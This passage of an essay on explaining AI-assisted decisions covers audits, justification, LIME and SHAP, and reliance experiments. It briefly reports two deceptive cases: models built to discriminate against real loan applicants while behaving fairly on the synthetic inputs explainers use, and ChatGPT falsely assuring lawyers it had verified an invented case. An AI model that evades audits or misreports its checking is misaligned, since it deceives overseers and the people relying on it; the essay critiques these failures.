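People also want explanations in order to detect discrimination, and here Krishnan has a stronger case. An auditor can compare a model's results for different groups without knowing how it works, and developers have methods for correcting the biases that auditors find.

US employment law already relies on statistics of this kind. Vredenburgh describes a rule of thumb under which regulators look for a group whose selection rate is 80 per cent or less of the rate for the most successful group. If an employer hires 30 of every 100 male applicants and 20 of every 100 female ones, the women's rate is 67 per cent of the men's, so the employer has to justify its hiring practice. In this system, an audit shows where explanations are still needed.

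Audits have the advantage of not depending on the decision-maker's curiosity. Alex Chan tested this curiosity in a 2025 working paper, *Preference for Explanations*, which the blog post *When people rely on A.I. to avoid ethical challenges* (2026) describes. Participants acted as loan officers and used an AI's predictions to decide on real $10,000 loans. According to Harvard's D3, some avoided explanations that could have confronted them with discrimination and their own pursuit of profit. When Chan replaced the demographic information with arbitrary details, financial incentives made almost no difference to how often people avoided explanations. Participants seemed to object to extra information only when it was morally uncomfortable.

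The people best placed to stop a biased decision may therefore be reluctant to look at the explanation that would reveal it. An auditor has less reason to avoid it, but audits detect patterns and can miss isolated mistakes. If the baker lost his loan because the bank confused him with someone with the same name, the bank's statistics could still look perfect. Small groups are also hard to audit, because a few unusual decisions can look like bias or hide it.

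### Justifying the decision instead

Babic and colleagues would require models to be reliable and justifiable. They call a model justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical justification for how the expected benefits and harms of using it fall on different people. They think meeting both requirements can make an opaque model trustworthy, whereas an explanation may not address the moral question. For example, if a hospital's model predicts when a patient will die, explaining the prediction to him wouldn't settle whether the doctors should have told him about it.

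Their main case is a patient called Tom, whom an automated system has placed low in the queue for a kidney. A post hoc method such as LIME could give Tom a simplified account of how the model ranked him, but this would not show that his place was fair. To justify it, someone would have to compare his need, his chance of a successful transplant and his expected years of good health with those of the other patients. There might also be considerations, such as race or religion, that nobody should use even if they would improve the results.

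Babic and colleagues then imagine a kidney queue that seems indefensible. The first fifty places go to white patients aged 51 to 60 in poor health, and the next fifty to Black patients aged 21 to 30 in good health. Tom, who is Black, is number 57. Someone might defend the queue by saying that the process was neutral because coin flips determined the order. Babic and colleagues allow that chance might be a fair way to distribute scarce vaccines in an emergency, but they consider it a poor way to distribute kidneys in ordinary circumstances. They leave open how much a justification should depend on the process and how much on the outcome.

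The coin-flip defence is also factually implausible, because a random process would put all fifty white patients first only about once in every 100 billion billion billion queues. Anyone who saw this queue ought to suspect that the hospital had not really used coin flips, and could find out only by investigating how it ranked the patients. A justification that appeals to a fair process therefore depends on evidence that the process took place.

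The same is true in a less extreme example from the paper, in which a hospital decides to treat the sickest patients first during a flu outbreak and later finds that it was four times as likely to refuse Black patients as white ones. The rule may still be justified if the white patients really were sicker, but it may not be if the hospital's measure of sickness tends to miss illness in Black patients. The hospital needs a causal explanation of the disparity before it can tell whether the rule is justified.

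This makes the contrast between explanation and justification less sharp than Babic and colleagues suggest, though it doesn't mean that the institution needs an explanation of every individual decision. The institution could measure how often its test misses illness in each group, which would be a kind of audit. Babic and colleagues' proposal also overlaps with Vredenburgh's, since the reasons for a rule are much of what she means by an explanation. The main difference is that she requires the rule to be at least approximately the one the institution follows.

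That requirement matters when several decisions would each be justifiable. Suppose the bakery and a café have equally weak accounts, and the bank could reasonably lend to either or refuse both. The bank's model ranks the café higher because of its postcode, so the bank lends to the café and turns the baker down. If the baker complains, the bank can truthfully cite his weak accounts. Someone who reviewed only his file would find a good reason for the refusal and never learn that the postcode had made the difference.

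Babic and colleagues recognise a similar problem in a footnote to their comparison with appeals judges, who normally ignore a trial judge's private motives. Evidence that the trial judge had taken a bribe would be relevant, yet the bribed judge may have written an excellent opinion. If a hidden motive can matter in court despite good stated reasons, it presumably can at the bank too, and the baker would need an explanation or an audit to uncover it.

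The proposal is more convincing as an account of what people such as Tom should hear. Babic and colleagues doubt that anyone should automate justifications, because choosing between moral considerations is a job for people. For many decisions, they would let applicants request a justification instead of sending one to everybody. They think having to give one can restrain the powerful and make them reflect, but acknowledge that a justification can also be used merely to placate people.

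### When a more accurate model doesn't help

Buijsman challenges the reliability argument without disputing its premise that only outcomes matter. He points out that in high-stakes settings a person usually decides whether to act on the model's output. An accurate model improves decisions only if that person follows it when it is right and overrides it when it is wrong.

Buijsman's first figures come from *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023), a study by Schemmer and colleagues. Participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, saw the verdict of a system that was 86 per cent accurate, and could then change their answers. They earned extra money for correct answers. Buijsman reports that they were right 55.5 per cent of the time without the system, little better than guessing, and 53.9 per cent of the time with it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer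 72 per cent of the time.

These figures are hard to reconcile. Out of 1,000 reviews, the participants working alone would judge 555 correctly and the system 860, a difference of 305. If they had switched to the system's answer in a random 28 per cent of their disagreements with it, they would have gained about 85 correct answers and scored around 64 per cent. To do as badly as they did, they must have switched mostly when the system was wrong, or the system must have been less accurate on the reviews they saw than it was overall. The drop of 1.6 points is therefore weak evidence that accurate advice makes people's judgements worse. More likely, the advice did them little good because they usually ignored it.

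Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) reports the opposite problem among 181 professional recruiters who evaluated 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters whose system was 85 per cent accurate did worse overall than those whose system was 75 per cent accurate. According to Buijsman, they also spent less time on the task and clicked less. More experienced recruiters did better than less experienced ones with the weaker system but worse with the stronger one. Dell'Acqua suggests that people given good advice can stop paying attention.

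Simply telling people how accurate a system is may not help much. Buijsman cites a 2019 experiment by Yin and colleagues in which participants who were told that a model was 95 per cent accurate agreed with it 81 per cent of the time, while those who were told it was 60 per cent accurate still agreed with it 75 per cent of the time. Feedback on the model's actual performance had a clearer effect.

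All of this supports Buijsman's claim that a model's accuracy doesn't determine how good the final decisions will be, but it doesn't show that explanations would improve those decisions. He reports that in most experiments, feature attributions and counterfactuals improved decisions little or not at all. He notes that people who see these explanations are also no better at predicting what the model will do, and infers that the explanations didn't make them understand it. He therefore thinks we can learn little from these experiments about how understanding a model would affect people's decisions.

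He may be right, but this reading makes his view hard to test, since he could dismiss any disappointing explanation as not having produced understanding. The few studies he cites in which explanations did help are more useful evidence. In some of these, researchers tailored the explanations to the task so that people could check the answer more easily, and people relied less on wrong answers. In a 2024 study by Spatola, people solved reasoning puzzles with a chatbot that gave either bare answers or answers with explanations. Those who saw bare answers relied on it more, and kept doing so after it began to make more mistakes.

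Buijsman also argues that explanations help people correct mistakes later. Tesla's driving software once mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, and their similar shape and colour make the cause easy to guess. The causes of many other errors are less obvious, and engineers who don't know why a model made an error may struggle to prevent the next one. He admits that knowing the cause may not be enough, because engineers often have few ways to change a model's behaviour besides retraining it on different data.

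A supporter of reliability has a simpler answer, which is to remove the person from the decision. If the hotel-review system had decided everything by itself, it would presumably have been right 86 per cent of the time, and nobody could have ignored it. The recruiters' inattention would also stop mattering if they had no part in the decision. Buijsman grants that if an opaque system leads to better results, there is no objection to it based on outcomes. His case then depends on the other reasons for explaining decisions, such as self-advocacy and the legitimacy of those in power.

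### Leaving the model opaque and explaining the decision

Buijsman would avoid having a loan officer refuse a loan after a model recommends it, but he would still let hospitals and banks use opaque models where people can explain the final decision without referring to the models.

One of his examples is a system that helps doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and recommends tests that would reduce their uncertainty, but doesn't tell them whether the patient has sepsis. The doctors make the diagnosis from test results that they know how to interpret. If the patient's family asks how they reached the diagnosis, they can answer fully without mentioning the AI.

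In a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, an AI system replaced one of the two radiologists who normally examine each scan. The remaining radiologist worked independently, and if either flagged a scan, the woman went for further tests. Buijsman reports that this saved a lot of work and detected more cancers. The radiologist had no advice to follow or ignore, so there was no problem of reliance, and the final diagnosis depended on the later tests.

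The third example is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee assesses the rest without the AI's help, and is told only that these are complicated cases needing human attention. She pays many of them. When she rejects a claim, she has her own reasons and can discuss them with the claimant.

A bank could handle loans the same way. The model would approve the safest applications and send the bakery's to the loan officer without showing her the 31 per cent. She would read the accounts, ask about the gap in the rental record, and decide. If she refused the loan, she could tell the owner exactly why, and nobody would need an explanation tool. But she would lose any useful information in the score.

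She might also guess that the model had given the bakery a bad score, because otherwise the file would not have reached her. More importantly, the model would still affect who could be refused. Suppose two neighbourhoods each send the bank 1,000 equally good applications. The model automatically approves 800 from the first and 500 from the second, and the officers approve half of the remainder from each. The first neighbourhood then gets 900 loans and the second 750. Every refused applicant has spoken to an officer who can explain her decision. These explanations may all be sincere and sensible, but none of them explains why the second neighbourhood got 150 fewer loans.

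Buijsman regards automatic approvals as unproblematic because nobody needs to contest them. That is true of the people who receive them, but other applicants might want to know why an officer is examining their applications when a neighbour's was approved automatically. The officers can't tell them because they know nothing about the model. An auditor could discover a disparity between neighbourhoods by comparing how often their applications go to an officer, and the bank would then have to find out what the model was responding to.

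## What a fixed list of important features tells a reasoner

Under Buijsman's proposal, the loan officer never sees the model's score. Many explanation tools instead show her the score and a short list of the features that influenced it most. If Brand and Nannini are right, such a list is valuable to the extent that she can reason with it. What she can infer from it depends on how the software calculates the numbers.

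### How LIME approximates a model

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, or Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. LIME is model-agnostic because it only has to run the model on new inputs, so it works as well on three hundred decision trees as on a neural network. It is based on the idea that even a very complicated function can look almost straight over a short stretch.

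To explain one output, LIME makes up thousands of variants of the case, for instance by deleting words from a text or changing some of the details on a loan application. It runs the model on every variant and records the outputs. Then it looks for a simple formula, a weighted sum of a few features, that reproduces those outputs as closely as possible. It chooses the formula g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))²

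where f(z) is the opaque model's output for variant z, g(z) is the simple formula's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as z becomes less like the original case. A cap on the number of features keeps the formula short enough to read. The weights in g are the explanation.

LIME's numbers describe how the model behaves near this applicant, and they may be quite wrong about applicants who differ from her more. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that if the model is strongly nonlinear even close to the case, there may be no faithful formula of this simple kind. The numbers also depend on which variants the software randomly generates. Ribeiro and colleagues consider LIME fairly robust to this, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) treats the random sampling as a source of uncertainty that should not be overlooked. An officer with only one printed list can't tell how much a second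 run would have differed.

### How SHAP divides up a score

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on an idea from game theory. When several players earn a payoff together, the Shapley value gives each player the average of what he adds, taken over every order in which the players could have joined. SHAP treats the features as the players. The payoff is the difference between this applicant's score and the average score, and the share of feature i is

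φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here n is the number of features, S is a set of features that doesn't include i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The sum runs over every such set. v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before i, and the second is what feature i adds to the expected output once S is known.

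Suppose a plumber applies for a loan, and the bank's model uses only income and debt. The average predicted risk of default is 0.30. Given only the plumber's income, which is low, the expected risk is 0.40. Given only his debt, which is high, it is 0.50. Given both, it is 0.70.

| Order in which the features become known | Income adds | Debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10 | 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 |
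| Debt, then income | 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 | 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 |
| Average | 0.15 | 0.25 |

Income gets 0.15 and debt 0.25. Together they make 0.40, which is exactly how far the plumber's risk is above average.

Lundberg and Lee show that this is the only way of dividing up the score that has three properties: the shares add up to the score, a missing feature gets nothing, and a feature's share never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more. The number of sets to consider grows from four with two features to more than a billion with thirty, so the software usually has to estimate the shares.

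Because the shares add up, the list can look more complete than it is. Low income alone raises the risk by 0.10, and high debt alone raises it by 0.20. Together they raise it by 0.40, and SHAP splits the extra 0.10 equally between them. The officer sees 0.15 for income and 0.25 for debt, and can't tell that the combination adds risk. An ordinary SHAP list therefore doesn't show how considerations affect one another, which Baum and colleagues wanted explanations to do.

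### What it means to know only the income

Most models can't run with a blank where the debt should be, so the software has to fill it in. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) distinguish two ways of doing this and call the choice between them a catch-22. The conditional method averages over debts typical of people with the plumber's income. The interventional method combines his income with the debts of borrowers at all income levels.

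With the conditional method, the shares depend on what the bank counts as a separate feature. Suppose its records also include monthly repayments, which rise and fall exactly with debt. Adding them gives the model no new information, and its predictions could stay the same. But three features now divide the 0.40, with about 0.167 going to income and about 0.117 each to debt and repayments. Income has replaced debt at the top of the plumber's list, although nothing about him or his score has changed.

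The interventional method never gives a share to a feature that the model ignores. But it runs the model on people who couldn't exist, such as someone with a large debt and no repayments. The model wasn't trained on such people, so its outputs for them are close to arbitrary, yet those outputs affect the plumber's list. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and others exploited this weakness in 2020 by building models that discriminated against realistic applicants but behaved differently on the artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair.

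### Two models with the same list

The plumber may want to know whether paying off half his debt would get him the loan. Suppose he owes 40,000 euros and, for simplicity, the software compares him with a single typical borrower who owes 10,000. SHAP runs the model on only four cases: the plumber, the typical borrower, someone with the plumber's income and the typical debt, and someone with the typical income and the plumber's debt. It will give him the same attributions for any two models that produce the same outputs in these four cases.

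In one model, risk rises steadily with debt. For someone with the plumber's income, it goes from 0.40 at 10,000 euros to 0.70 at 40,000. In another model, risk jumps to 0.70 once the debt passes 15,000 euros and then stays there. The plumber's list is "income 0.15, debt 0.25" in both cases, but halving his debt from 40,000 to 20,000 euros would lower his risk to 0.50 under the first model and leave it at 0.70 under the second.

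The bank could compare him with thousands of past borrowers instead of one, but the attributions would still depend only on averages. Two models can have the same averages and still give different results at 20,000 euros.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. It applies to SHAP and to other methods whose shares add up in the same way, provided the model is reasonably flexible, as most neural networks are. Someone might use the attributions to decide whether lowering the debt would lower the risk. In the worst case, her success rate when it would and her success rate when it wouldn't add up to no more than 100 per cent, which she could achieve by tossing a coin. A positive share for debt therefore doesn't imply that more debt would raise the score, and a share of zero doesn't imply that the model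 is insensitive to debt.

These are worst cases, and a list may be a good guide to a particular model. If the model is linear, the attributions show which way each feature pushes the score. But an officer who needs an explanation probably doesn't know what her model is like, and Bilodeau and colleagues also found failures on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out. For the plumber, someone could enter a debt of 20,000 euros and look at the new score, which isn't possible with a printed list.

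Albini, Dervovic and Long (2021), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, also note that it is often unclear how people should use attributions to get a better outcome. They propose choosing the comparison group with that purpose in mind, and this choice can change the attributions a lot. Suppose a linear model adds one percentage point of risk for every 1,000 euros of debt. The plumber's debt gets 30 points if the comparison group owes 10,000 euros on average, but only 5 if the group owes 35,000. Both numbers are correct, but the officer can't interpret either without knowing the comparison group.

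As with the bakery's rental record, these numbers don't show whether debt *ought* to count. If the model had used the plumber's number of children instead of debt, and the four risks had been the same, the formula would have given the number of children a score of 0.25.

### Robbins's case against explanation tools

Robbins thinks this gap undermines the ethical case for explanation tools. He first asks whether anyone can check an output independently. If a system classifies a mole as cancerous, a doctor can do a biopsy. Once she has the result, learning that the system responded to the mole's edge gives her no further control over the diagnosis. In games, the outcome can serve as the check. During a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, DeepMind's program AlphaGo played a move that people found bizarre, but the rest of the game showed that it was brilliant.

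People have no such check on the claim that someone is a good candidate for a job. Even if she does well, another applicant might have done better, and hiring committees can reasonably disagree about what "good" means. Robbins argues that in these cases people need to evaluate the criteria themselves. When a committee member says that publications matter, the others can ask her why. If a tool puts publications at the top of a list, the committee learns that they counted but gets no reason why they should.

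He compares using such a tool to hiring an outside committee to guess how the original committee chose a winner. The outside committee sees the applications and the winner's name but doesn't speak to any of the original members. This places "an opaque process on top of an opaque process". He concludes that explanations are unnecessary when people can verify the output and inadequate when they can't. He thinks they have some value for research, since an unexpected feature in a good cancer model might be worth investigating.

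The argument about verifiable outputs holds only if someone verifies them. Doctors may biopsy every mole the system flags, but they are unlikely to biopsy every mole it classifies as harmless, and missing a cancer is usually worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. If the system classified a mole as harmless because of a plaster next to it in the photograph, the doctor would want to know before sending the patient home.

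Loans don't fit neatly into either category. Robbins treats a rejected application as unverifiable, and the officer can't know whether the plumber will repay the loan when she makes her decision. But the bank will eventually find out, though only if she approves the loan.

When an output can't be verified, the tool can't defend a criterion, but the officer may not need it to. If postcode is at the top of her list, she can see the problem herself. Robbins replies that the model may be using a combination of features that stands in for race without anyone recognising it. He is right that an innocent-looking list proves little, but a list can still expose a bad ground for a decision.

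Ribeiro and colleagues, for example, trained a classifier to tell whether internet messages came from a discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism, and it was right 94 per cent of the time on messages held back for testing. Using LIME, they found that for one message it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. This could be checked against the training data, where 99 per cent of the messages containing "Posting" came from the atheism group. If the classifier had been sorting job applicants, finding such a fault would presumably have had some ethical value.

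### Checking a translation without knowing the language

Robbins also doubts that anyone can tell whether an explanation is accurate. Machine learning is useful partly because it finds patterns that people can't put into words, so he regards an explanation as a translation from a language that nobody can read. If someone tells you that a German sentence means "have a nice day", you can't judge the translation unless you know German.

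But you can sometimes test a translation by checking what it implies. If someone tells you that a German sign says the bridge is closed, you can walk to the bridge and look. You can test attributions in a similar way. A deletion test removes features from the input, starting at the top of the list, and measures how quickly the output changes. An insertion test starts with none of the features and adds them in the same order. If removing the supposedly most important feature hardly affects the output, the list is probably wrong.

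*CafGa* (Boyle, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that draws both curves for explanations of language models. In its example, a model correctly declines to recommend a restaurant that serves only steak tartare to a customer who won't eat raw meat. An explanation that scored whole sentences had a fidelity of 0.77, while one that separated out the important phrases had 0.96. Ribeiro and colleagues similarly suggest measuring how well LIME's formula matches the model on the variants and showing the user the result. Neither check requires understanding the model's internal workings.

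These tests have problems too. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* that the results of deletion tests can depend on how researchers remove a feature, and that different measures of faithfulness can disagree. Researchers can also plant a known pattern in artificial data and check whether an explanation shows it, but a model may perform well without using that pattern. So people can assess how faithful an explanation is only imperfectly, and an officer who has only a printed list can't assess it at all.

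*In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) replies to critics by comparing these tools with human experts. Experts often make good decisions and then give reasons that are partly reconstructed, and people trust them anyway because of their record. Oh thinks approximate explanations of AI can be justified too, if researchers state their limits and test them empirically.

Oh's argument is about science, where a researcher can treat an attribution as a hypothesis and test it by experiment. Robbins already accepts that use. But the loan officer has to decide about the plumber without an experiment. Oh also excludes methods that do no better than random attribution, citing Bilodeau and colleagues, so the defence may not cover SHAP when people use it to answer what-if questions.

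### Whether explanations improve decisions

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (2020), an early experiment, compared people who had no AI, AI predictions alone, or predictions with explanations. The predictions tended to help, but the explanations added no specific benefit. This result doesn't support the idea that people might decide better with an imperfect list than with a bare score.

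Later research found much the same. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined the results of 27 articles on classification tasks. People who had AI predictions with explanations did better than people working alone by 0.52 standard deviations, but better than people who had predictions without explanations by only 0.09. If scores in an experiment had a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, these differences would be about eight points and just over one point.

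Even the small difference may be an overestimate. It was 0.05 and not statistically significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, compared with 0.28 in those with a high risk. Feature attributions had an average benefit of 0.11 and counterfactuals had none, though the differences between types of explanation could easily be due to chance. Results also varied somewhat around these averages, so explanations may help more in some tasks than in others.

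Better scores wouldn't necessarily mean that people were reasoning better, because people can improve their scores by agreeing more often with a system that is usually right. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) therefore distinguishes compliance from appropriate reliance, which requires people to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment with a system that was right 75 per cent of the time. Participants relied on it appropriately in 61.8 per cent of trials when they saw only its overall advice, and in 63.9 per cent when they also saw explanations in ordinary language. The rate rose because participants followed the advice more often and most of it was good, not because they got better at distinguishing good advice from bad.

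Across the whole experiment, 750 of every 1,000 pieces of advice were correct, and participants rejected 208 of those. They rejected only 97 of the 250 incorrect ones. They therefore responded correctly 639 times, whereas following every piece of advice would have been correct 750 times. An explanation that simply persuaded people to stop thinking and follow the advice could have looked very successful in this experiment.

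This can't happen if the system is right only half the time. In *Unveiling the hidden layer* (2026), Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues asked 200 people whether used cars were worth more than $15,000. Participants made their own estimate, saw the AI's, and could then change their minds. The model was 98 per cent accurate, but the researchers altered some of its inputs so that its advice was right only 50 per cent of the time. About half the participants also saw SHAP explanations.

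Matschak and colleagues conclude that explanations can make people rely on AI more without helping them recognise when they should. Participants who found the system more transparent were more likely to switch to its answer, both when it was right and when it was wrong. However, the researchers randomly assigned only the explanations, and trusting people may have been more inclined both to call the system transparent and to follow it. Participants who saw SHAP explanations gave up correct answers for incorrect ones only slightly more often than the others, and the correlation of 0.105 in a sample of 200 could well be chance. The experiment provides little evidence that the explanations helped and only weak evidence that they did harm.

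### Whether more accurate explanations would help

One possible reason for these disappointing results is that the explanations weren't faithful enough. Baer and colleagues tested this by controlling how accurate the explanations were. They showed 200 people wavy lines that an AI had supposedly sorted into two classes. Each line's class depended on whether it contained a particular peak or valley, which was hidden among random bumps of about the same size. A heatmap highlighted the part of the line the AI had supposedly used, and participants predicted the AI's answer. They did 20 practice trials with feedback, then 20 test trials without it.

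Baer and colleagues used no real AI, so they knew exactly which part of the line mattered. One group saw heatmaps centred on that part. For the other three groups, the researchers shifted the highlighted region so that only 85, 70 or 55 per cent of it overlapped with that part. Guessing would give 50 per cent accuracy.

| Correctness of the heatmap | Average accuracy on the test | Participants who could name the AI's rule |
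|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

People did clearly worse at 70 per cent correctness than at 100, but reducing it further to 55 made no meaningful difference. The comparison between 85 and 100 per cent was inconclusive. A developer who raised a tool's correctness from 55 to 70 per cent might therefore report real progress without helping its users.

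A perfectly correct heatmap wasn't enough for most people either. In the group that had one, 23 of the 51 participants got at least 80 per cent of the test right, while many of the others did little better than guessing. Of those 23, only 12 could name the rule. Nine described a wrong one, and two said they had found no pattern or described only the heatmap. Even for these 23, being able to predict the AI was partly separate from being able to say what it was doing, which an officer needs to do when explaining a refusal to the plumber.

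The task was deliberately abstract so that participants couldn't rely on prior knowledge, whereas a loan officer knows a lot about debt. Every group also saw heatmaps, so the experiment can't show whether bad heatmaps were worse than none. But participants were poor judges of whether the explanations had worked. In the 70 per cent group, 40 per cent agreed that they understood how the AI worked, as did 37 per cent in the 55 per cent group, although on average they could predict its answers hardly better than a coin toss.

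## What makes an explanation tool something one can reason with

Participants in Baer and colleagues' experiment could look at a heatmap but couldn't question it. If they suspected that a certain peak decided the class, they couldn't flatten it and see whether the AI's answer changed. A loan officer with a printed list of attributions is in much the same position. If she misunderstands how the score works, she can't use the list to discover her mistake. She would have less trouble with a colleague, because she could ask him what he meant.

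### How people explain their judgements

For the doctoral thesis *What do you base that conclusion on?* (University of Gothenburg, 2026), Berman studied how doctors explain their judgements to patients and to each other. In one Norwegian consultation, a doctor suggests a lung X-ray, and the patient asks why. The doctor says her oxygen level is a bit lower than he would expect. She asks what it is, and he tells her it is 93 per cent when it should be about 95. Then she asks whether a low level could be a sign of poor lung function. She couldn't have asked this at the start, because she didn't know her oxygen was low.

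Berman found that people often explain a judgement by arguing for it, but leave out part of the argument. He borrows two terms from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin. A datum is a particular fact that supports a claim, and a warrant is the general rule that connects the fact to the claim. One doctor gave a patient a datum (her oxygen was low) but left out the warrant (low oxygen can indicate a lung problem), so the patient asked about it. Another doctor, explaining why a lung transplant wasn't feasible, gave only warrants, such as the rule that surgeons don't do transplants in cases of cancer, and left the patient to apply them to his own case.

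The medical material has only twelve dialogues, and Berman found the four Norwegian ones by searching for the word "why", so it can't show how common this way of explaining is. But he found the same pattern in an experiment in which people chatted about an AI system's assessments of their personalities.

A feature attribution gives the officer a fact about the case with a number attached, but no warrant for drawing a conclusion from that fact. Berman describes a real example at the Swedish public employment service, where a neural network estimates whether a jobseeker will find work within six months. Caseworkers see ten factors that influenced the estimate, such as the person's city and length of unemployment, but not how each one counted. One caseworker complained that staff sometimes can't understand "what tilts the scale".

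The psychologist Denis Hilton, whose work Berman draws on, argued that explanations have to follow the ordinary rules of conversation. A good explanation is relevant to what the listener wants to know, and no longer than she needs. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, lists four properties of the explanations people give each other, which he first set out in 2019. These explanations are contrastive (they answer "why this rather than that?"), selective (they pick a few causes out of many), interactive, and causal.

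A complete account of an opaque model would break most of these rules. Berman gives the example of a credit model made of 100 decision trees. A faithful explanation might start with the fact that 88 of the trees voted against the applicant, then list about a dozen conditions for the first tree before moving on to the second. A SHAP list is short enough, but it compares the applicant with only one baseline, usually the average borrower. It doesn't show the officer why a plumber scored worse than an electrician with the same debt.

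Conversation also helps people tell an explanation from an argument when the same words could serve as both. Douglas Walton, a philosopher of argument, and his co-author Floris Bex distinguish an explanation, which helps someone understand, from an argument, which tries to convince her of something still in dispute. "His debt is too high" could be either. If the loan officer can ask a further question, she can find out whether it is an explanation of what produced the score or an argument for refusing the loan.

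### Five conditions

Brand and Nannini want the officer to take part in the decision as an interlocutor, but they don't specify what she would have to be able to do. One way to fill this in is to say that she can reason with a tool to the extent that she can:

1. ask her own question, including why the model gave this result rather than another;
2. follow up on the answer;
3. put forward a consideration that counts against the advice;
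4. see the advice change in response, or see her disagreement go on record;
5. find a person who answers for what the tool told her.

Asking questions and following up help her understand the score, and the other conditions matter once she disagrees with it. The advice shouldn't have to change every time she objects, because officers are sometimes wrong and a credit model that changed its score after every objection would soon be useless. But if the bank records objections, its validation team can investigate when twenty officers object to the same thing.

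The fifth condition applies Sparrow and colleagues' point about machine testimony. It matters because the officer can't check most of the tool's statements about the model.

### Trying out a smaller debt

The plumber from the last section owes 40,000 euros and wants to know whether paying off half would help. His risk would fall from 0.70 to 0.50 under the model in which risk rises steadily with debt, but stay at 0.70 under the one in which it jumps at 15,000 euros.

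A fixed chart looks the same in both cases, so the officer can only guess.

A what-if display lets her type in 20,000 and read off the new risk. She can then try 16,000 and 14,000, and may discover the jump. She hardly needs anything more sophisticated for this question. In *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022) point out that such displays can't handle every follow-up question and still require expertise, because users must know which analysis to run.

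She can also change only the inputs the model already uses. Suppose half of the plumber's debt is a loan on a van that he has agreed to sell next month. She can enter the smaller debt, but she can't enter her reason for thinking that figure is right, which is that the sale is nearly certain.

### From a typed question to a run of the model

TalkToModel, the system that Slack and colleagues built, lets her ask questions in ordinary language. It is a grounded assistant, meaning that its answers come from running the model. Before anyone uses it, the software creates a grammar for the bank's data that lists the permitted operations and the feature names. The operations include selecting cases, changing a feature, computing a predicted probability, finding counterfactuals and looking for patterns in the model's mistakes.

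When the officer types her question about the plumber, a language model translates it into a formal query, which would be roughly:

filter (this applicant) → change (debt, set to 20,000) → likelihood

The software blocks any output that would break the grammar, so the query always runs. The grammar can only raise, lower or set a value, not halve it, so either the language model has to work out the figure of 20,000 or she has to type it. The software then applies the query to the credit model and puts the result into a sentence template. She would read something like "for this applicant, with debt set to 20,000, the predicted risk is 0.50", or 0.70 under the other model. If she then asks about paying off three quarters, the software reuses its last selection, so she doesn't have to name the plumber again.

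The weak point is the translation. Slack and colleagues tested it on 200 reworded questions about a German credit dataset, and their best version produced exactly the right query 63.5 per cent of the time. It got 74.6 per cent right when its training examples had included the same combination of operations, but only 44.6 per cent when the combination was new. The measure is strict, since one wrong detail makes the whole query count as wrong, and the language models of 2022 were much weaker than today's. But a mistranslation is awkward because the officer gets a correct answer to a different question. The template partly protects her by repeating the conditions, so she would probably notice if the sentence wrongly began "with debt increased by 20,000".

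"Why" questions are harder than "what if" questions. When the officer asks why the plumber's risk is so high, TalkToModel gives her a feature attribution. It first computes several, using LIME with different settings and a version of SHAP, and picks the one that does best on a test of faithfulness. The test adds small random changes to the features at the top of each list and measures

average of |f(x) − f(x + noise)|

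where f(x) is the model's output for the plumber. If a list has picked out the right features, disturbing them should move the output a lot. But this measures only what happens close to the plumber's actual figures. Under the model with a jump at 15,000 euros, small changes around 40,000 leave his risk at 0.70. Debt would score zero on this test, although SHAP gives it the largest share. So an assistant that answers "why" with an attribution inherits the problems of attributions, however natural the conversation feels. Its "what if" answers don't have these problems, because they report what the model did when someone ran it.

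### When a language model composes the explanation

The officer could instead paste the plumber's application and his SHAP list into a general chatbot and ask whether halving the debt would help. She might well be told that debt is the biggest factor in his score, so a large repayment should lower his risk considerably. That conclusion holds for only one of the two models, and nothing she pasted in distinguishes them. A more capable chatbot with the same information could improve on this answer only by telling her that the list can't settle the question.

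Follow-up questions may not expose the problem either. Berman recalls two American lawyers who used ChatGPT for research in 2023 and asked whether one of the cases it had cited was real. It replied that it had double-checked and that the case was in legal databases, but the case didn't exist. The lawyers had asked a good question, but the answer was generated text, just as the citation was. Berman calls a language model's after-the-fact explanation of a claim a reconstruction, which may be a good argument for the claim without being what led the model to make it.

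Replies can avoid stiff templates without being freely invented. Slack and colleagues suggested that language models might word the replies while the content still came from running the operations. The wording could then be as fluent as one liked, as long as the officer could see the query and the number it returned.

A well-designed assistant also has to say when it has no answer. In Berman's model dialogues for such systems, a patient asks what caused her low oxygen level, and the system replies that it has no information about that. If the officer asked whether the plumber's debt was his own fault, an honest credit assistant would have to give the same reply.

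### Leaving the debt open

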